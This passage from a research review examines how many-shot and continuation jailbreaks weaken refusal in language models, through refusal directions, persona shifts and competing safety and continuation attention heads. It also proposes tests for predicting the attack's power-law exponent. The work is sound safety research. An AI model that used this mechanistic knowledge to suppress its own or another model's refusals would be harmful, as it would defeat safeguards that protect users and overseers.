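Jailbreaks appear to weaken this signal. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) reports that adversarial prompts markedly lower the cosine similarity between a model's activations and the refusal direction. Many-shot prompts might also lower it, a little more with each shot. But a model that is about to comply would probably show a weaker refusal signal whatever the reason, so a drop in similarity would not by itself explain why the model complies.

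The guess might also be wrong. Models seem to represent whether a request is harmful separately from whether to refuse it, and *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (2026) cites causal evidence that a model can fail to refuse a request it represents as harmful. *HARC* (2026) compared how three attacks affected both representations while the model processed the prompt. One attack suppressed refusal and left the harmfulness signal intact, another suppressed harmfulness while activating refusal, and the third suppressed both. None of the three was a many-shot attack, and their patterns differ too much to give more than a little basis for predicting what a many-shot attack would do.

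Alternatively, the examples may affect refusal only indirectly. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* places refusal after persona in the causal chain. If the same holds for many-shot prompts, the examples might first change which character the model is playing, which would then weaken refusal. Measuring the persona and refusal directions at each number of shots would show whether one changes before the other.

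Such measurements could also help interpret Ackerman and Panickssery's experiment, in which fine-tuning removed the downward slope on most tests. If the persona signal still grew with each shot in the fine-tuned model, the model would have learned to detect the pattern without following it. If the signal stayed flat, training would have blocked an earlier step.

### Competition between attention heads

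Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, provide the most detailed causal evidence, but for a different jailbreak, which exploits a model's tendency to continue the text it is given. In two open models with 7 billion parameters, they found a small set of attention heads that strongly influenced whether the attack worked. They disabled these heads one at a time, calling a head a safety head if the attack then succeeded more often and a continuation head if it succeeded less often.

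This sorting partly guarantees that the two groups will appear to have opposite effects. A second experiment, in which Deng and colleagues amplified the heads instead of disabling them, gives more independent support. Amplifying the safety heads lowered the jailbreak success rate, and amplifying the continuation heads raised it. They limited each reply to 32 tokens, so the experiment mostly concerns how a reply begins.

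Many-shot jailbreaking might involve a similar competition, since a long run of compliant answers also pushes the model to continue a pattern. But the attack Deng and colleagues studied contains no examples, so their results cannot show how the balance between the two groups would change from 10 shots to 100. That balance could shift gradually or suddenly. Explaining a power law would require measuring each group's contribution at many different numbers of shots.

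### What a mechanistic explanation would have to show

A mechanistic explanation of the power law would have to identify the attention heads that respond to the examples and show that they cause the effect. Disabling those heads should flatten the curve, while disabling an equal number of other heads should not. Copying their outputs from a prompt with 128 shots into a prompt with none should make the harmful answer about as likely as it is with 128 shots.

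The last requirement is a prediction of the exponent, made from internal measurements before anyone fits the curve. For yes-or-no questions, this is fairly simple in principle. Suppose that the examples push the model's activations along some direction, by s units each time the number of shots doubles. Suppose also that steering experiments show that each unit adds g nats to the log-odds of the harmful answer. The log-odds then rise by g·s per doubling. Well past the point where the harmful answer becomes more likely than not, the NLL shrinks by a factor of e^(g·s) per doubling, which is a power law with exponent

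α = g·s / ln 2

For example, if s is 0.5 and g is 2, the predicted exponent is 1/0.693, or about 1.44. A measured exponent of 0.5 would then count against the explanation.

By this calculation, the NLL follows a power law only if the position along the direction keeps rising by the same amount each time the number of shots doubles. If the position rises by the same amount with every single shot, the NLL will fall exponentially. If it levels off, the NLL will too. On this account, an attention head that only averages the examples would make the NLL level off, because the average settles towards a fixed value.

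The published evidence falls well short of these requirements, as the table shows.

| Work | What it examined | Did it intervene on the model? | Number of examples | Harmful examples? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anil and colleagues | Representation of speaker labels | No | Ordinary conversations | No |
| Hendel and colleagues | Task vectors | Yes | About 10 | No |
| *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* | Heads that carry function vectors | Yes | 10 | No |
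| Yin and Steinhardt | Induction and function-vector heads | Yes | 10 | No |
| Xiong and colleagues | Attention to examples and to other tokens | Yes | At least 64 | No |
| Bertsch and colleagues | Attention between examples | Yes | About 2,000 | No |
| *Persona Vectors* | Directions for bad traits | Not in the test with examples | Up to 20 | Yes |
| Deng and colleagues | Safety and continuation heads | Yes | None | Harmful requests only |

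None of these works predicts an exponent from internal measurements. The only one to use examples of bad behaviour used at most 20, and the one that used thousands of examples did not look for specific components.

The most practical place to start would be an open model that researchers have already measured on the personality questions. Bigelow and colleagues have steering results and curves up to 128 shots for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so they have estimates of something close to g. They lack a record of how far the examples move the activations at each number of shots.

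### Closed models and limited tools

Most of the original curves come from Claude 2.0, and only Anthropic can examine its internals. Outsiders can send text to a commercial model and read the reply, and some companies also provide token probabilities. That is enough to plot a curve, but recording an activation or disabling a head requires the model's weights. Sometimes outsiders can't even plot the curve, as with Google DeepMind's models in the original comparison. When Bertsch and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, their limited access meant they could not restrict its answers to valid categories, as they had for most of the open models.

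Outsiders can study an open model instead, but its weaknesses may differ from those of the closed one. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) tested how much weaknesses differ between models. They took 75 base models with a billion parameters each, from three separate training runs on each of 25 datasets. They made two safety-trained versions of each base model, using the same examples in a different order, and tested the resulting 150 models on 3,212 jailbreak prompts.

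| What the two models share | Correlation between their rates of not refusing each prompt |
|---|---|
| The same base model | 0.984 |
| The same training data, but separate runs | 0.811 |
| Neither the data nor the run | 0.779 |

Repeating the initial training on the same data thus changed which prompts worked almost as much as repeating it on different data. Of 91 attack templates, the most effective one was the same for both models in only 27% of pairs trained separately on the same data. An outsider who trained a copy of a company's model using its full training recipe could not assume that the copy would have the same weaknesses.

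This result applies to particular prompts, while the power law describes an average over many. The general shape does seem to carry over between models, since all five in the original comparison eventually showed a straight line on the personality questions. But the heads responsible might differ from model to model. Yin and Steinhardt found unusually low function-vector scores in Llama 2 7B and could not establish why. An explanation from one open model would therefore need checking in others before anyone applied it to Claude or GPT.

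Companies that do have full access also face limits. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey published in November, describe an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what researchers understand about how they do it. They doubt whether current methods are enough for the failures that matter most and that behavioural tests handle badly. They also advise caution about what to conclude from finding information in a model's activations. This caution applies to the label experiment, because a model can represent who is speaking without that affecting whether it complies.
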